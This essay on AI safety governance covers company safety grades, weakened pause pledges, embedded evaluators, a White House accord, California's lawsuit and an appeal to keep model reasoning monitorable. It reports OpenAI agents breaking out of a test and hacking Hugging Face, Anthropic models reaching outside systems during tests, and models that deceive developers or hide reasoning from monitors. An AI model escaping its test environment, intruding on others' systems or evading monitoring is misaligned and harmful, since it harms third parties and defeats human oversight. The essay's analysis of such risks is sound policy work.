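Whether a company signed these agreements is a poor predictor of its grade. Mistral signed both the Seoul commitments and the EU Code but ranked last, and the reviewers still urged it to publish a full framework. Meta rejected the Code and was the only company whose grade improved.

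The grades are partly a matter of opinion, because each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute also campaigns, and one indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. But the reviewers gave credit where they saw real work, such as OpenAI's outside testing and Anthropic's tests for models that deceive their developers. The top three companies do a good deal of what their frameworks describe. However, no company got more than a D+ for its plans to keep control of much more capable AI. Fortune (2025) had reported Ds and Fs in this category seven months earlier.

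### Anthropic drops its unconditional pledge to pause

The promise to pause was the hardest to keep. Anthropic promised in its first framework to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, whatever its competitors were doing. It weakened this commitment in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

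This may be true, but it was just as true in 2023. By 2026 Anthropic stood to lose more by keeping its promise. In the earlier example of a cooperation problem, a developer that alone adopts a costly safety practice gets 2.4 instead of 3, and Anthropic had promised to accept that loss indefinitely. Its change of mind is not surprising, although many people had considered it the developer most committed to safety.

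OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped pledges to pause, according to the Future of Life Institute, whose reviewers thought this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". All three, along with Anthropic, had promised at Seoul not to develop a model whose risks they could not control. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it with anything durable. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic made its change, but the law allows a developer to weaken its framework if it explains why.

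Conditions that refer to competitors can also weaken standards gradually. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measured their models' risk relative to other companies' models. If each developer allowed itself to release a model up to 10 per cent riskier than the riskiest one available, eight successive releases at that limit would more than double the risk (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.1) without any developer breaking its own rule.

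By July 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. But their support depended on other well-resourced companies, including Chinese ones, stopping at the same time under terms everyone could verify. No company offered to go first or defined what would start or end the pause. Like the earlier pledge that needed all ten signatures, this condition gives each company a veto. If five developers each had an 80 per cent chance of agreeing, and their decisions were independent, all five would agree only about a third of the time.

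### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 the companies made a less demanding promise. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with roughly the same access as employees, and Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic's models had also reached the systems of outside organisations during tests.

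A developer that lets evaluators in gives up some secrecy and may face some embarrassment, but it doesn't have to stop selling anything. Letting evaluators in also helps with the cooperation problem, because competitors are more likely to keep a promise if they can check that others are keeping theirs. The table lists the terms the companies have since agreed to.

| Developer and evaluator | Scope | Rules on publishing |
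|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Six METR employees with office space, company computers and access to internal systems | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Six people for four months, studying whether models could work against their developers unnoticed | Two reports; OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information |
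| OpenAI and METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its priorities within the agreed scope |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, over six weeks | No public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Analysis of what happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

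Anthropic has come closer to what it promised. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported in October that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, got roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR still could not see customer data, legally privileged information or details of the models' architecture. Anthropic's other outside evaluators have less access, and those on the lowest tier need the company's permission to publish.

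OpenAI signed its agreements on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's promise of "deep access", including to source code, training data and monitoring systems. The AI blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the terms fell well short of Altman's pledge. The projects are short, and the evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal messages and aren't checking whether the company follows its own safety rules. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also called the terms a retreat. The published terms support their main point, though the researchers may hold a grudge. OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase, so it could still widen access.

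Neither company defined employee-level access before making the matched pledge, so each could say it had embedded evaluators whatever access it gave them. Such promises usually have this weakness. A few days before Anthropic's announcement, Reuters reported that both companies wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish.

The evaluators' independence is also a problem, because the companies choose who examines them. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for its work, although the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

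Even a fully independent evaluator can't certify that a model is safe. Alex Mallen of the research non-profit Redwood Research told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very difficult to learn from a test how a model will behave in other settings. Evaluators are probably better at checking whether a company did what it said it would, but OpenAI's agreements don't include such checks.

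### The White House accord and a lawsuit

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) signed an accord that extended outside evaluation to more companies. Each company promised to control and monitor its models, set up an internal team to check the controls, hire an external auditor or evaluator, and make an independent board committee responsible for the results. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the accord is voluntary. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method.

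The signatories met officials again on 3 December and agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. The White House said they would also "aim" to have their board committees meet by then, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. These dates make it easier to see who is late, but there is no penalty for missing them.

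The accord has already had some effect, since OpenAI linked its November agreements to it. But Altman had promised embedded evaluators more than two weeks before he signed the accord, so OpenAI might have made similar agreements without it. The accord's terms are also less demanding than Altman's promise, and OpenAI can now point to them instead.

California posed a stronger threat. On the same day that OpenAI signed with its evaluators, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company over the attack on Hugging Face. He accuses it of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's unfair competition law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, and describes the attack as one of 80 known incidents. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones, according to Associated Press' *California Sues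 OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has faced.

The court has not decided the case. If Bonta wins, the loss of profits could far exceed a $1 million fine. Other developers would then have a reason to improve their controls whatever they had written in their frameworks, because general laws against harming or misleading the public don't let a company choose its own standard.

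### An appeal to keep models' reasoning readable

Researchers have also tried to keep developers from moving to a new architecture. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and people or other programs can read these steps for signs of misbehaviour. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025), researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations urged developers to preserve this way of monitoring models.

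They asked developers to measure how much the written reasoning reveals, publish the results, and consider them when deciding how to train a model and whether to release it. They were particularly concerned about architectures that would reason in long lists of numbers without ever putting the steps into words. They did not ask for a ban, and a developer with good enough safeguards of another kind could still choose such an architecture.

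Developers may have a commercial reason to want a model that passes lists of numbers, rather than tokens, between reasoning steps. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most about 17 bits of information to the next step, while a list of 4,000 16-bit numbers can carry 64,000 bits. A model might not use most of this capacity, but if the switch made reasoning cheaper or better, a developer could gain by switching while others did not. The appeal includes no means of preventing this.

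OpenAI says it follows part of the advice. When it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it said it had not directly supervised their written reasoning during training, to avoid teaching them to write what the supervisor wanted to see. But it said this had been its practice since its first reasoning model in 2024, so the appeal can't have prompted it. The practice has also required little sacrifice from OpenAI so far.

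The practice may also become less useful. Bonta's lawsuit cites a research report in which OpenAI found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Some of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers doubt that safety should depend on reading a model's reasoning at all, because "detection is not prevention". If developers come to agree with these reviewers, they will have less reason to reject a faster architecture whose reasoning is harder to read.

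### Could law freeze today's methods?

Laws written around current practice might make it harder for developers to adopt better methods, which would be a serious problem if the shared methods turned out to have a common weakness. The EU Code requires what the Commission calls state-of-the-art practices, and California asks developers to describe how they use "industry-consensus best practices". Both phrases favour what most developers already do.

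The rules leave developers a lot of room to choose their methods, however. California requires a developer to explain its thresholds and safeguards, but not to use human feedback or any other particular method. A company that wanted to control a model with mathematical proofs, as ARIA once hoped to do, could describe the proofs in its framework. The Code's safety chapter recognises alternative methods if a developer can show that they are at least as safe. Companies can also comply with the AI Act without signing the Code. Under the Act, the AI Office is to encourage revisions of the Code as new standards emerge.

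These provisions make an unusual method legal, but using one may still cost more. A developer that follows the Code can cite its text, while one with its own method has to persuade regulators that the method works. Paying lawyers to do this is much easier for a company the size of Meta than for a small laboratory.

The laws' definitions may be a bigger problem than the methods. California's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, a threshold that suits an industry in which more computation has usually meant more capable models. If a new approach produced equally dangerous models with a hundredth of the computation, the law would not cover them. California's Department of Technology therefore has to recommend each year whether to update the definitions, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025), but the legislature does not have to follow the advice.

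The White House accord could do more to entrench today's methods than either law. Its signatories are supposed to meet regularly to agree on safety standards and best practices. They know the subject well, but five of them develop models in much the same way and the sixth sells the chips. None of them is developing a fundamentally different approach.
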